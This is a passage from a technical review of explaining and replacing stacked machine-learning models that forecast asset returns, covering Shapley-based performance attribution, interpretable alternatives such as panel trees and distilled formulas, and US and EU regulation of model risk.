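The actual alpha was 19.45 percent, so the faster method overstates the total by more than eight percentage points. It also gives five of the 20 groups the opposite sign. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that SPPC is worth the extra computation.

That conclusion depends on the purpose. A fund that wants to divide the alpha among its predictors needs contributions that add up. But a fund that is about to lose its risk data and will not retrain the model would do better to use the 7.94, which measures the effect of neutralising the group while all the others remain.

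*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) explains why the separate effects of changing each part of an investment process may not add up to the total change in performance. It uses Shapley values to divide that total among the parts, which can include a return forecast, a limit on borrowing or a rule against holding certain companies. In one example, a benchmark returned 6.4 percent. Changing only the allocation between countries would have returned 5.2 percent, changing only the choice of stocks would have returned 9.4 percent, and changing both returned 8.3 percent. The Shapley values are −1.15 percentage points for countries and 3.05 for stocks, which add up to the 1.9-point difference between the final return and the benchmark.

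If two parts of a process are perfect substitutes and either one alone would raise performance by 1, adding each separately to the benchmark credits both with 1. Removing each separately from the complete process credits both with 0, while the Shapley value credits each with 0.5. In simulated portfolios that combined five return signals with a tax rule and a limit on risk, Moehle and colleagues also found that adding one part at a time generally gave too much credit and removing one at a time gave too little.

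In the XGBoost strategy, however, removing one group at a time overstated the groups' contributions. Moehle and colleagues recalculated the best portfolio after each removal, so the remaining signals could compensate. The trees in the XGBoost model stayed fixed, and many of their splits work only in combination. Neutralising one group can therefore reduce the contribution of others, just as setting momentum to zero in Model B also removes volatility's effect.

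### Including trading costs

A predictor that changes quickly can earn good returns before costs and lose money after them. Liang and colleagues trace each predictor's influence through every step from the portfolio's weights to its net Sharpe ratio. They use statistical arbitrage, a strategy of betting that recent stock returns not explained by broad market factors will reverse. The data cover 346 large US companies, with daily trading from 2006 to 2024.

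Liang and colleagues trained two models, a set of boosted trees and a neural network, on 18 predictors. The models output portfolio weights instead of return forecasts. The researchers trained them to maximize the Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.05 percent of the value traded.

To measure a predictor's influence, the method multiplies it by a factor λ, which is normally 1, and asks how fast a result changes as λ moves away from 1. This slope is the attribution φ. A change in the weights changes both the returns and the turnover, so the attribution of the average net return is

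φ(net return) = φ(gross return) − c × φ(turnover)

where c is the cost per unit traded. If μ is the average daily net return and σ is its volatility, the attribution of the annual Sharpe ratio is

φ(Sharpe ratio) = √252 × [σ × φ(μ) − μ × φ(σ)] / σ²

with 252 trading days in a year. The formulas show whether a predictor helps by raising returns, reducing risk or saving costs, which a Shapley value for the Sharpe ratio alone would not.

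In the first step, Liang and colleagues approximate the slopes of the portfolio weights with SHAP values, but the two differ when predictors interact. For Model B at m = 1 and v = 0.5, the slopes with respect to λ are 0.8 for momentum and 0.4 for volatility, while the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.2.

To check the result, Liang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio using more than 500 groups of predictors. Across all predictors and years, these values had a correlation with their faster attributions of about 0.76 for the boosted trees and 0.90 for the neural network. The faster method therefore works reasonably well, especially for the network. But both methods use the same realised returns, so their agreement does not show that the predictors' contributions will continue.

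Trading costs affect the neural network's results most. It traded 26.7 percent of its portfolio's value on an average day. At a cost of 0.05 percent of the value traded, this comes to 252 × 0.267 × 0.05, or about 3.4 percentage points a year, and reduces the average return from 6.01 to 2.65 percent. Thirteen of the 18 predictors contributed positively to the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only six did after costs. Two of the thirteen, a stock's latest unexplained return and the model's prediction of its next one, became the most harmful predictors after costs. Both had only a modest effect on the portfolio weights but caused a lot of trading.

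### How much of this is noise

Liang and colleagues also tested whether each predictor's contribution in each year differed from zero. At the 5 percent level, about 5 percent of the tests should be significant even if every true contribution is zero:

| | Tests | Expected by chance | Significant, gross Sharpe ratio | Significant, net Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 278 | 14 | 28 (10.1%) | 26 (9.4%) |
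| Neural network | 342 | 17 | 24 (7.0%) | 33 (9.6%) |

Liang and colleagues see the results as evidence that some contributions are distinguishable from noise. This is probably right for the tests as a whole, since three of the four cases have nearly twice as many significant results as chance would produce. But about half of the significant contributions could be false alarms, as could more than two thirds of those for the network's gross Sharpe ratio. The excess over chance is also uncertain because all the tests for a given year use returns from the same days.

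The remaining 90 percent may still be nonzero. The Sharpe ratio itself has a standard error of about 1 over one year, so a single year of returns is too short to measure most contributions to it. A manager who drops predictors because their bars are negative in one year's chart would therefore mostly be reacting to chance.

Contributions to turnover are much easier to estimate, because they depend on the model's own trades and hardly at all on market news. Liang and colleagues compared each model's contributions in its validation year with those in the following year. For turnover, the median correlation was 0.94 for the trees and 0.99 for the network. For the net Sharpe ratio, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.22. Typically, about 56 percent of predictors kept the sign of their contribution to the Sharpe ratio, slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

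### Using the explanation to trade

Even weak persistence can be useful. Liang and colleagues used each model's past contributions to the net Sharpe ratio to adjust its predictors for the following year, without retraining the model. They multiplied helpful predictors by up to 1.5 and harmful ones by as little as 0.5. A second version accumulated the adjustments from year to year, within limits of 0 and 3. They also tried averaging the adjustments from the two models. The net Sharpe ratios were:

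| Adjustment | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.575 |
| Own contributions, latest year | 0.670 | 0.685 |
| Own contributions, accumulated | 0.664 | 0.825 |
| Averaged over both models, latest year | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Averaged over both models, accumulated | 0.756 | 0.780 |

All eight results are better than no adjustment, and six of the improvements are significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. The best figures, 0.756 for the trees and 0.825 for the network, come from different rules, and an investor in 2006 would not have known which to choose. The last rule did well for both models, so the finding does not depend entirely on choosing the best rule in hindsight.

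The network's improvement came from trading less. Under its best rule, average daily turnover fell from 26.7 to 13.0 percent, while the Sharpe ratio before costs dropped from 1.31 to 1.15. This fits the evidence on persistence, since contributions to turnover are the part that past data can predict. A simple rule that slows all trading might have achieved much of the gain, but Liang and colleagues measure the improvement against the unadjusted portfolio. The trees' result is more interesting because their turnover rose slightly and the gain came from a higher Sharpe ratio before costs.

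### What it would take to explain a stack

None of these applications appears to use a stack with a trained meta-learner. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say that SPPC works for an ensemble of models, and software for performance-based Shapley values can handle an equally weighted average. Liang and colleagues average the adjustments from two models, but each model still has its own portfolio.

With a linear meta-learner, the Shapley values of the stack's forecast are the weighted sum of those of the base models' forecasts. Contributions to a Sharpe ratio can't be combined this way, because the stack's forecasts rank the stocks differently and produce a different portfolio. A researcher still needs to compute the base models' forecasts only once for each group of predictors, and can then combine them using the meta-learner's weights and build the portfolios. With a nonlinear meta-learner,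 the whole stack has to run on every row of background data before any averaging.

The computation is large even for one model. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues needed

20 groups × 588 months × 2,000 stocks × 75,000 background rows × 100 orders

which is about 176 trillion forecasts. These took 580 core-months, meaning the work of one processor core for 580 months, or 18 days on a thousand cores. Once they had stored the forecasts, they could divide up any performance measure almost instantly. A stack of five models with similar speed would take about 2,900 core-months, or three months on a thousand cores. Using a tenth as many background rows, which gave Goulet Coulombe and colleagues similar results, would reduce this to about nine days. Explaining all 207 characteristics separately would multiply the cost by ten.

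Liang and colleagues' method needs far fewer calculations, but it requires portfolio weights that change smoothly with the forecasts. A fund that buys the top fifth of stocks does not meet this condition, because a small change in a forecast usually has no effect on its portfolio and occasionally moves a stock in or out completely. To use the method, the fund would need a smoother rule, such as weights proportional to the forecasts.

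Dividing performance among the base models instead of the predictors takes much less computation. Kim and colleagues do this for an ensemble's accuracy, and a fund could use Moehle and colleagues' approach to do it for a Sharpe ratio. With five base models, the fund would need to run 32 backtests and refit the meta-learner for most of them. The result would show whether the neural network improves the stack's performance, but not which of its predictors are responsible.

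## Replacing the stack with a readable model

Explaining a stack can take an enormous amount of computation, and the explanation can still mislead. A fund could instead forecast returns with a model simple enough to read, which would need no separate explanation. The main objection is that a readable model may be less accurate.

### The case for readable models and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for replacing black boxes. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, for example in medicine or criminal justice, call for models designed to be interpretable from the start, because explaining a black box afterwards is likely to prolong bad practices and can do great harm. A surrogate can also disagree with the stack it explains, as the linear surrogate in the running example did about the sign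 of volatility's contribution. A readable model that issues the forecast itself avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate surrogate.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most users of machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know whether one would have been as accurate. It also notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where one error does little harm.

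Return forecasting resembles both kinds of task. A fund, like an advertiser, expects many of its forecasts to be wrong and relies on the average. But all its positions come from the same model, so a fault in the model can affect the whole portfolio at once.

The usual reply to Rudin is that small gains in accuracy are profitable in markets. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, a regression on three predictors had an R² of 0.16 percent and the best neural network had 0.40 percent. For well-calibrated forecasts, R² is the square of the correlation between forecasts and returns, so the correlation rises from 0.040 to 0.063, or by 58 percent. In a simple model of a fund that makes many independent bets, the fund's Sharpe ratio rises by the same proportion. If switching to a readable model lowered R² by those 0.24 percentage points, the fund could therefore lose a large part of its profit.

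That profit also has to exceed trading costs. Corporate bonds trade infrequently, and Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti (2024) found in *The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race* that even the latest machine-learning strategies for them had an alpha of zero or less relative to the bond market after costs. Better forecasts are worth little if they are mainly for securities that are expensive to trade.

### Penalised linear models

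The elastic net chooses the coefficients b to minimise

Σ (r − Σ b(j) z(j))² + λ₁ Σ |b(j)| + λ₂ Σ b(j)²

The first term is the squared forecast error. The penalty on absolute values sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the penalty on squares shrinks the rest. Readers can see from the coefficients how each input changes the forecast. In Model A, 0.6m − 0.2v, a stock at the top of the momentum ranking has a forecast 0.6 percentage points higher than a stock in the middle with the same volatility, whether that volatility is high or low.

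A linear model can't represent the interaction term, 0.4mv, in the example stack 0.5m − 0.1v + 0.4mv. If this stack described expected returns exactly and had an R² of 0.40 percent, the best linear model would have an R² of 0.33 percent, which is 83 percent of the stack's.

On real stocks, the measured loss of accuracy from using a readable model varies by study. The elastic net trailed the best network by 0.29 percentage points of R² in Gu and colleagues' tests, but by only 0.03 points in Barendse and Cheng's, which differed in several aspects of design. Much of the original gap may therefore have had little to do with linearity.

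Results for US corporate bonds also show that penalties matter. In *International Corporate Bond Market* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a strategy based on ordinary regression had a Sharpe ratio of 1.03, while the machine-learning models reached between 1.40 and 1.86. Those models include penalised linear ones, which are also readable, so the gap doesn't measure the performance lost by using a readable model.

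### Additive models with a few interactions

An explainable boosting machine replaces each straight line of a linear model with a curve. Microsoft Research developed the method, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced together with its software. For returns, the forecast is

r̂ = b + Σ f(j)(z(j)) + Σ f(j,k)(z(j), z(k))

The first sum covers every predictor, and the second covers only a few selected pairs. The curves come from a restricted form of boosting:

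1. Fit a very small tree to the returns using only the first predictor, and add a small fraction of its output to the forecast.
2. Fit another small tree to the remaining errors using only the second predictor, and continue through the list.
3. Return to the first predictor and repeat. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) puts the number of iterations at up to ten thousand.
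4. Add up all the trees for each predictor. Their sum is that predictor's curve, which the software can store as a lookup table.

A user reads the model from the curves and a coloured grid for each pair of signals. The example stack already has this form, with two straight lines and one pair. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, momentum contributes 0.5, volatility −0.05 and their interaction 0.2, for a total of 0.65. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes such explanations of single predictions as exact, because they are the terms the model adds up. The Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.05 split the interaction between the two signals, so a user can't see it separately.

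The curves still depend on a convention for dividing effects between single-predictor terms and pair terms. Since 0.4mv equals 0.4m(v + 1) − 0.4m, the same stack could have a momentum slope of 0.1 and a pair term of 0.4m(v + 1). A common rule requires each pair term to average zero over each of its predictors, which restores the slope of 0.5 when the signals are independent and centred on zero.

Most evidence that these machines match black boxes comes from classification, where the signal is usually much stronger than in monthly returns. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests from 2023 in which the machines performed about as well as XGBoost. In the closest test on individual stocks, Gu and colleagues' model with curves but no interactions scored only 0.19 percent, compared with 0.34 percent for boosted trees. Pair terms might close some of that gap, but with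 thousands of possible pairs and data this noisy, some useless pairs will look good by chance.

### Glass-box models of corporate bonds

The strongest claim for a readable model of returns concerns corporate bonds. *Glass Box Machine Learning and Corporate Bond Returns* (Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026) applies interpretable machine learning to a large set of bond characteristics. It reports state-of-the-art performance and concludes that its approach overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The model contains nonlinear effects and interactions, notably with the term structure of interest rates and economic uncertainty. These effects are stronger for small firms and long maturities. Investors can also see in advance what kind of bonds the model will choose.

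Bond returns may be easier to forecast than stock returns. *Predicting individual corporate bond returns* reports an out-of-sample R² of 4.48 percent, about eleven times the best figure Gu and colleagues report for stocks. One reason is that a bond's yield reveals much of its expected return.

In *Harness Machine Learning with Carry*, Qiao, Shi and Zhu (2025) compared machine-learning forecasts of bond returns with forecasts based on carry, the part of a bond's return that an investor can work out in advance from its yield. In 1.26 million monthly observations of US bonds from 1992 to 2019, a forecast based on carry alone had an R² of 2.95 percent, compared with 2.24 percent for the best machine-learning model of total returns. The most accurate forecasts combined carry with a machine-learning prediction of the change in price.

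A single readable number therefore beat the black box, but adding the black box to it improved the forecast further. As a compromise, a fund could keep the part of the forecast it understands separate and use an opaque model only for the rest. Stocks have no promised payments from which to calculate a similar yield, so a fund that forecasts their returns has no equally good starting point.

### Panel trees

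Cong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees*, designed a tree for portfolios instead of individual forecasts. An ordinary regression tree chooses each split to reduce the forecast error within one group of stocks. A panel tree chooses the split that most improves the Sharpe ratio of the whole portfolio:

1. Start with all stocks in one group, weighted by company size. Rank them on each of 61 characteristics every month and rescale the ranks to run from −1 to 1.
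2. Try splitting the group at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on every characteristic, which gives 244 candidate splits.
3. For each candidate, calculate the monthly returns R of the resulting groups and combine them with weights proportional to E[RR′]⁻¹E[R]. These weights favour groups with high returns and low risk and allow for how the groups move together.
4. Keep the split with the highest Sharpe ratio. Then try every possible split of every existing group, and continue until there are ten groups.

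The same splits apply in every month, so the tree fits on one page. In the tree for 1981–2020, the first split separates the 40 percent of companies with the weakest earnings surprises from the rest. Each branch then separates the fifth of stocks with the lowest dollar trading volume. These thinly traded stocks had higher average returns than the others after a good earnings surprise, but lower average returns after a weak one. A linear model would have had to give trading volume the same effect in both groups.

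Further splits isolate a group of about 112 stocks with good earnings surprises, low trading volume, high book-to-market ratios for their industry and high return on equity or assets. This group earned 2.46 percent a month above the risk-free rate. The worst group lost 1.14 percent a month. Both figures come from the same years used to choose the splits, so they overstate what an investor could have expected.

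For a proper test, Cong and colleagues grew trees on 1981–2000 and applied them to 2001–2020, then did the reverse. They compared a single tree with boosted sequences, in which each new tree adds to the Sharpe ratio of those before it:

| Sharpe ratio | Grown on, 1981–2000 | Tested on, 2001–2020 | Grown on, 2001–2020 | Tested on, 1981–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree | 7.13 | 3.23 | 5.83 | 4.35 |
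| 5 trees | 12.74 | 3.41 | 9.32 | 3.87 |
| 20 trees | 38.01 | 3.13 | 26.57 | 3.88 |

Twenty boosted trees did far better than a single tree on their training data but slightly worse on new data. Boosting also made the model harder to read.

A random forest of panel trees did better than the single tree. Each of its trees used ten characteristics drawn at random, and a penalised regression set the weights on all the groups. In 2001–2020, the forest's Sharpe ratio was about 4.0 with 2,400 groups and about 4.5 with 24,000. The single tree's ratio was lower by between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter. Each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.3 over 20 years, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap. However, Cong and colleagues describe the forest's estimation window as rolling, so part of its lead could come from newer data.

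This is the clearest measurement of how much performance is lost by using a readable model to forecast stock returns, because one study built both models from the same data with the same kind of tree. The Sharpe ratios are probably higher than a real fund would achieve, because they are calculated before trading costs and the tree's best group consists of thinly traded stocks.

### Networks of one-variable curves

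A Kolmogorov–Arnold network consists of curves that each take a single input. The network adds up the outputs of several curves and passes the sum to further curves. A theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold guarantees that sums of this kind can represent any continuous function of several variables. For example, Model B, 0.4m + 0.8mv, can do without its product:

0.4m + 0.2(m + v)² − 0.2(m − v)²

Every step is now a sum or a curve in one variable, and anyone can plot the curves. But the second curve shows the effect of momentum plus volatility, a quantity with no obvious economic meaning. With more layers, the inputs to the later curves become even harder to interpret.

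In *KASPER*, Oad, Pathak and colleagues (2025) used such a network to forecast daily returns. Its first layer assigns each day to one of three market regimes, and its second adds up curves specific to that regime. They tested the network on the last 15 percent of their Yahoo Finance data for 2018–2023. They report an R² of 0.89 and a Sharpe ratio of 12.02, but a total return of only 2.76 percent.

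These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported R² and a typical error of 0.46 percent imply that daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent. Someone who bought before every forecast rise and sold short before every forecast fall should have earned about 1 percent a day, but the average trade in the study's repeated tests earned 0.0069 percent. Either the positions were tiny or the accuracy figure is wrong. Misaligned dates could have made it wrong. The network relies mainly on the difference between opening and closing prices, and if its inputs included that difference for the day being forecast, they would nearly reveal that day's return.

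The study also does not show how much performance is lost by making the model readable, since it compares KASPER only with results that other papers report on different data. Users do not read KASPER's forecasts from the curves either. The "rules" for each regime are lists of the three predictors with the largest Shapley values, so KASPER needs the same kind of after-the-fact explanation as a stack.

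### Turning a network into a formula

Distillation uses a black box to discover a simple model that can replace it. In the example stack, volatility's Shapley value is −0.1v + 0.2mv. Plotted against volatility, this is a straight line for any fixed level of momentum, but its slope changes with momentum. A researcher who saw this could guess that the forecast contains the product of momentum and volatility, then estimate the coefficients of am + bv + cmv from past returns. This formula is fitted to the returns themselves, rather than to the stack's forecasts as a surrogate would be, and can be more accurate than the stack.

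*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* uses a milder version, in which SHAP values from a black box select the predictors for a readable model. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, went further and derived the shape of the formula. They studied individual trades in ten Nasdaq-listed stocks in June 2024, training on the first half of the data and testing on the second. They predicted the price change up to the next trade and that trade's signed volume, which is positive when a buyer initiates the trade and negative when a seller does.

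A neural network with three hidden layers received the returns and signed volumes of the previous 20 trades. SHAP showed that it relied mostly on the latest trade, in two ways:

- A purchase raised the forecast return and a sale lowered it. The effect grew with the size of the trade but levelled off for large ones.
- If the latest trade had not moved the price, the network forecast a further move in the direction of the trade. If the price had already moved, the network weakened or reversed that forecast.

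Naviglio and Lillo checked that averages computed directly from the data showed similar patterns. They then wrote the return as

r(t) = α + A tanh(βv) + sign(v) × [C − D tanh(λ|r|)] + u(t)

On the right-hand side, v and r are the signed volume and return of the previous trade, and u(t) is the unpredictable part. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and at −1 for large negative ones. The second term is the effect of trade size. The third pushes the forecast in the direction of the last trade when r is zero and in the opposite direction once |r| exceeds (1/λ) arctanh(C/D), a reversal that can happen only if D is larger than C. A second equation of the same form forecasts volume. The two equations have twelve parameters in total, while the network has 8,930.

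Averaged over the ten stocks, the results on the test data were:

| Out-of-sample R², percent | Returns | Signed volume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 20 trades | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Neural network, 20 trades | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Formula, latest trade only | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Formula, 20 trades with fading weights | 8.5 | 9.9 |

The formula with one trade predicted returns more accurately than the linear model for all ten stocks, and more accurately than the network for seven. The network did better for Apple, Intel and Tesla, so it may capture something that the formula leaves out. Naviglio and Lillo omitted an asymmetry between rises and falls to keep the formula simple.

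A formula can beat the network it was based on because it keeps the main pattern and leaves out the noise that the network fitted. But this network was a fairly easy benchmark, since it had the same design for every stock and, for volume, did worse than the linear model on three of the ten stocks. A better-tuned network or a stack might have beaten the formula.

A stack that forecasts monthly stock returns would also be harder to distil. Naviglio and Lillo had two kinds of input and a strong pattern that they could confirm in raw averages. A stack with 94 characteristics and an R² of 0.40 percent would produce many faint patterns, and a researcher could easily turn a chance one into a formula that looks convincing.

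### Whether readability costs accuracy

These results do not establish a general trade-off between readability and performance. The single panel tree did worse than the forest, but carry beat machine learning on bonds and a twelve-parameter formula beat a neural network on trades. Readable models seem to do best when a few variables account for most of the predictable variation. An opaque model has the best chance of an advantage in forecasting monthly stock returns, where many weak predictors may interact.

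If many different models are almost equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon property, one of them may be simple enough to read. This isn't guaranteed, and none of these studies compares a readable model with a stack that uses a trained meta-learner to forecast individual stocks. A fund would have to run that comparison on its own data and put equal effort into tuning both models.

Comparing the stack's returns with the readable model's can reveal only a large difference in performance. If the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.9, then 20 years of data measure the difference between their Sharpe ratios with a standard error of about 0.1. A true advantage of 0.1 for the stack would be valuable, but the data could not reliably distinguish it from zero. A fund therefore often cannot tell whether a black box is giving it a small gain, which weakens both the claim that funds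 need black boxes for such gains and the claim that a readable model performs just as well.

### Correlated predictors in readable models

A readable model shows exactly which predictors it uses, but that choice can be arbitrary when predictors are correlated. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a medical study, notes that training an explainable boosting machine on one predictor at a time reduces the effects of correlation. Each training step is very small, which keeps the first predictor from absorbing everything it shares with the second. If the true expected return is (x1 + x2)/2, the machine gives x1 and x2 nearly equal weight.

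Sharing an effect between correlated predictors can also be wrong. Suppose that the true expected return equals x1, that x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, and that the machine fits straight lines instead of curves. If it stops training early, it could arrive at 0.58x1 + 0.40x2. This model captures about 97 percent of the predictable variation, so it would be very hard to tell from its accuracy that x2 does not belong.

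Trees have the opposite problem, because each split can use only one predictor. In simulations, Cong and colleagues added redundant characteristics correlated with the true ones. The panel tree usually split on the true characteristics in its first few splits, but used redundant or useless ones more often when some of the true ones were missing from the data.

Trees grown on real data also change when the sample does. When Cong and colleagues grew 1,000 trees on random samples of months, with 20 random characteristics available to each, the earnings surprise supplied the first split in 51 percent of the trees that could use it. They also grew 20 trees on different economic conditions, such as months with high or low inflation. The first split used the earnings surprise in seven of these and, in two others, the stock's abnormal return around the earnings announcement, which reflects much of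 the same news. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between periods, but a fund couldn't tell that from reading only one of the trees.

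## What financial regulators ask for

Most of the main rules for banks, funds and trading firms require a firm to test its models, limit the damage they can do and name the people responsible for them. Explanations can help with this work, but the main rules do not require a firm to explain every forecast of a stock's return. How much a firm has to explain depends on its type and where it operates.

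### Why regulators want explanations

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues wrote *Managing explanations* (2025) for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. The paper gives supervisors' reasons for wanting models to be explainable. One is to check that a model is sound. The paper cites the Swiss regulator FINMA, which observed in 2024 that nobody can critically assess results that they cannot understand, explain or reproduce.

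An explanation can also reveal faults that don't show up in test scores. If a stack is accurate only because someone misdated a predictor by a month, its test results will still be excellent. But if an attribution chart showed that predictor far above the others, a validator would have a reason to check the dates.

Supervisors also want to hold someone accountable. A manager can hardly take responsibility for a model whose behaviour nobody at the firm can describe.

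The argument about protecting clients comes mainly from lending and insurance, where a model can discriminate against the person it assesses. A model that forecasts returns assesses a company's shares, so clients face different risks, such as unsuitable advice, a misleading description of how a fund invests, or a model that favours the firm's interests over theirs.

### Crowded trades and market stability

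The remaining reason is risk to the whole market. If many funds train similar models on the same data, they may buy and short the same stocks. A loss at one fund can then force it to sell, which lowers prices and causes losses at the others. In August 2007, several quantitative funds that traded US stocks lost heavily within days, although the overall market moved much less. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions.

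Suppose a fund holds shares equal to half a day's trading volume and sells no more than a tenth of the volume each day, to avoid pushing down the price. It needs five days to sell everything. If ten funds each hold the same position and together stay within the same limit, they need fifty days. A fund that looks only at its own position would greatly underestimate the risk.

Explanations are a poor way to find such crowds. Suppose that one fund's model uses only twelve-month momentum, another's uses only six-month momentum, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9. The funds' interventional SHAP reports will credit different predictors. Yet if both predictors follow a normal distribution, about 70 percent of the stocks in one fund's top tenth are also in the other's. Explanations can also suggest a crowd where there is none, because two models with identical importance scores can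 make opposite trades.

A regulator looking for crowded trades needs data on positions, borrowing and how quickly funds can sell. Large US hedge-fund advisers already report this kind of data confidentially on Form PF. Explanations of the funds' models could help after a regulator finds a crowded trade, for example by showing that several funds hold the same stocks because they rely on the same vendor's data.

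### Which firms the rules cover

The same stack can face different rules depending on who uses it:

| User | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) | Banking rules, strictest for models that set capital |
| Fund manager | Investment Advisers Act and SEC rules | Fund laws (the UCITS and AIFM directives) |
| Trading firm or broker | SEC market access rule | Algorithmic trading rules in MiFID II |
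| Adviser to the public | Fiduciary duty, or Regulation Best Interest for brokers | Suitability rules in MiFID II |

A large financial group may belong in every row of the table. A hedge fund that trades through a bank is not subject to the model rules that apply to the bank, but the bank will set its own limits on the fund's orders and borrowing.

### US banks and SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had guided model risk management since 2011, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

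The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition covers a stacked model that forecasts stock returns but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

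In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They consider both too new and too fast-changing. The same footnote confirms that the principles apply to other AI models, so the guidance still covers a stack of regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. It is harder to classify a stack in which a generative language model scores news articles and a meta-learner uses the scores. The natural reading is that the guidance covers everything in the stack except the language model, for which the bank would still have to choose suitable controls.

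SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that suffered large losses from an untested model could therefore face action.

The text mentions interpretability only once, in a passage about conceptual soundness, which concerns a model's design, assumptions and data. When evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank could use SHAP values, compare its stack with an elastic net, or do both.

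Earlier US guidance was more explicit. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners called for a decision on whether a model was explainable enough for its use when its soundness was hard to evaluate. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that booklet on the day the new guidance came out. The OCC also announced the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

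SR 26-2 has much more on independent review, which the agencies call "effective challenge". Reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. For a stacked return model, they might ask whether the meta-learner was trained on held-out forecasts and whether its estimated weights beat equal weights, neither of which a SHAP chart shows.

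The agencies also want banks to consider the risks that arise when models share data or assumptions. This applies within a stack too, because five base models trained on the same history of returns are not independent checks on one another.

Banks should also compare a model's output with what happened, but this is a slow way to test return forecasts. In any given year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has roughly a one-in-six chance of earning less than the risk-free rate, and a strategy with no skill has about the same chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1. A bank that relied only on annual profits could easily drop a good model or keep a useless one. Banks can detect other problems much sooner, including missing data, a jump in turnover and forecasts outside their usual range.

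The amount of work a bank does on a model depends on the model's importance. If a model affects few decisions and little money, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in its use. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval.

The principles also apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that buys a return forecast should still learn how the vendor designed the model and check its performance. The bank could ask the vendor for attributions, but it could not independently verify them without access to the model.

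### US funds, brokers and advisers

SR 26-2 does not cover independent hedge funds or mutual-fund companies. The main law for firms that manage other people's money is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. The Act makes an adviser a fiduciary who owes clients duties of care and loyalty. Under the SEC's interpretation, an adviser must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

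SEC rules require registered advisers to adopt written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. In the brochure they give to clients, advisers must describe their methods of analysis and the material risks of their main strategies. They must describe the method honestly but don't have to explain each forecast. These duties apply whether an adviser uses a stacked model or a spreadsheet, and the SEC has used its general powers in cases over faulty investment models.

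Brokers with direct access to an exchange must also follow the SEC's market access rule. Their systems must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or appear to be errors, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule applies whether the order comes from a person or a stacked model.

In July 2023, the SEC proposed going further, with a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, a term that covered regressions as well as neural networks. The rule would have applied when advisers or brokers used such technology in dealing with investors, including when they managed an account at their own discretion. Firms would have had to find any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors' and eliminate or neutralise its effect. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it returned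 to the subject.

A SHAP report would have been useful under that rule. If a model recommended funds and one of its inputs was the fee each fund paid the adviser, a large attribution to the fee would be a clear warning. A small attribution would be weaker evidence that the model didn't favour high-fee funds, because it can favour them through correlated predictors, such as fund type, while the fee's interventional SHAP value is zero. Directly comparing the fees on recommended and rejected funds would reveal the problem in both cases.

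### What the Financial Stability Institute paper proposes

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined model-risk guidance from five countries and found that most of it did not mention explainability. The need for it was implied by other duties, such as documenting a model's logic or making sure directors understand the model well enough to question it. The US documents they reviewed are no longer in force, but the paper's analysis of the underlying problem still applies.

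They distinguish explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output, from interpretability, which concerns whether a person can understand its inner workings. By these definitions, SHAP provides explainability without interpretability. Regulators do not use the words consistently. For example, the "interpretability measures" in SR 26-2 would presumably include SHAP.

The paper lists five weaknesses of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME:

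- They may misrepresent how the model actually reached its output.
- Small changes in the data can produce very different explanations.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
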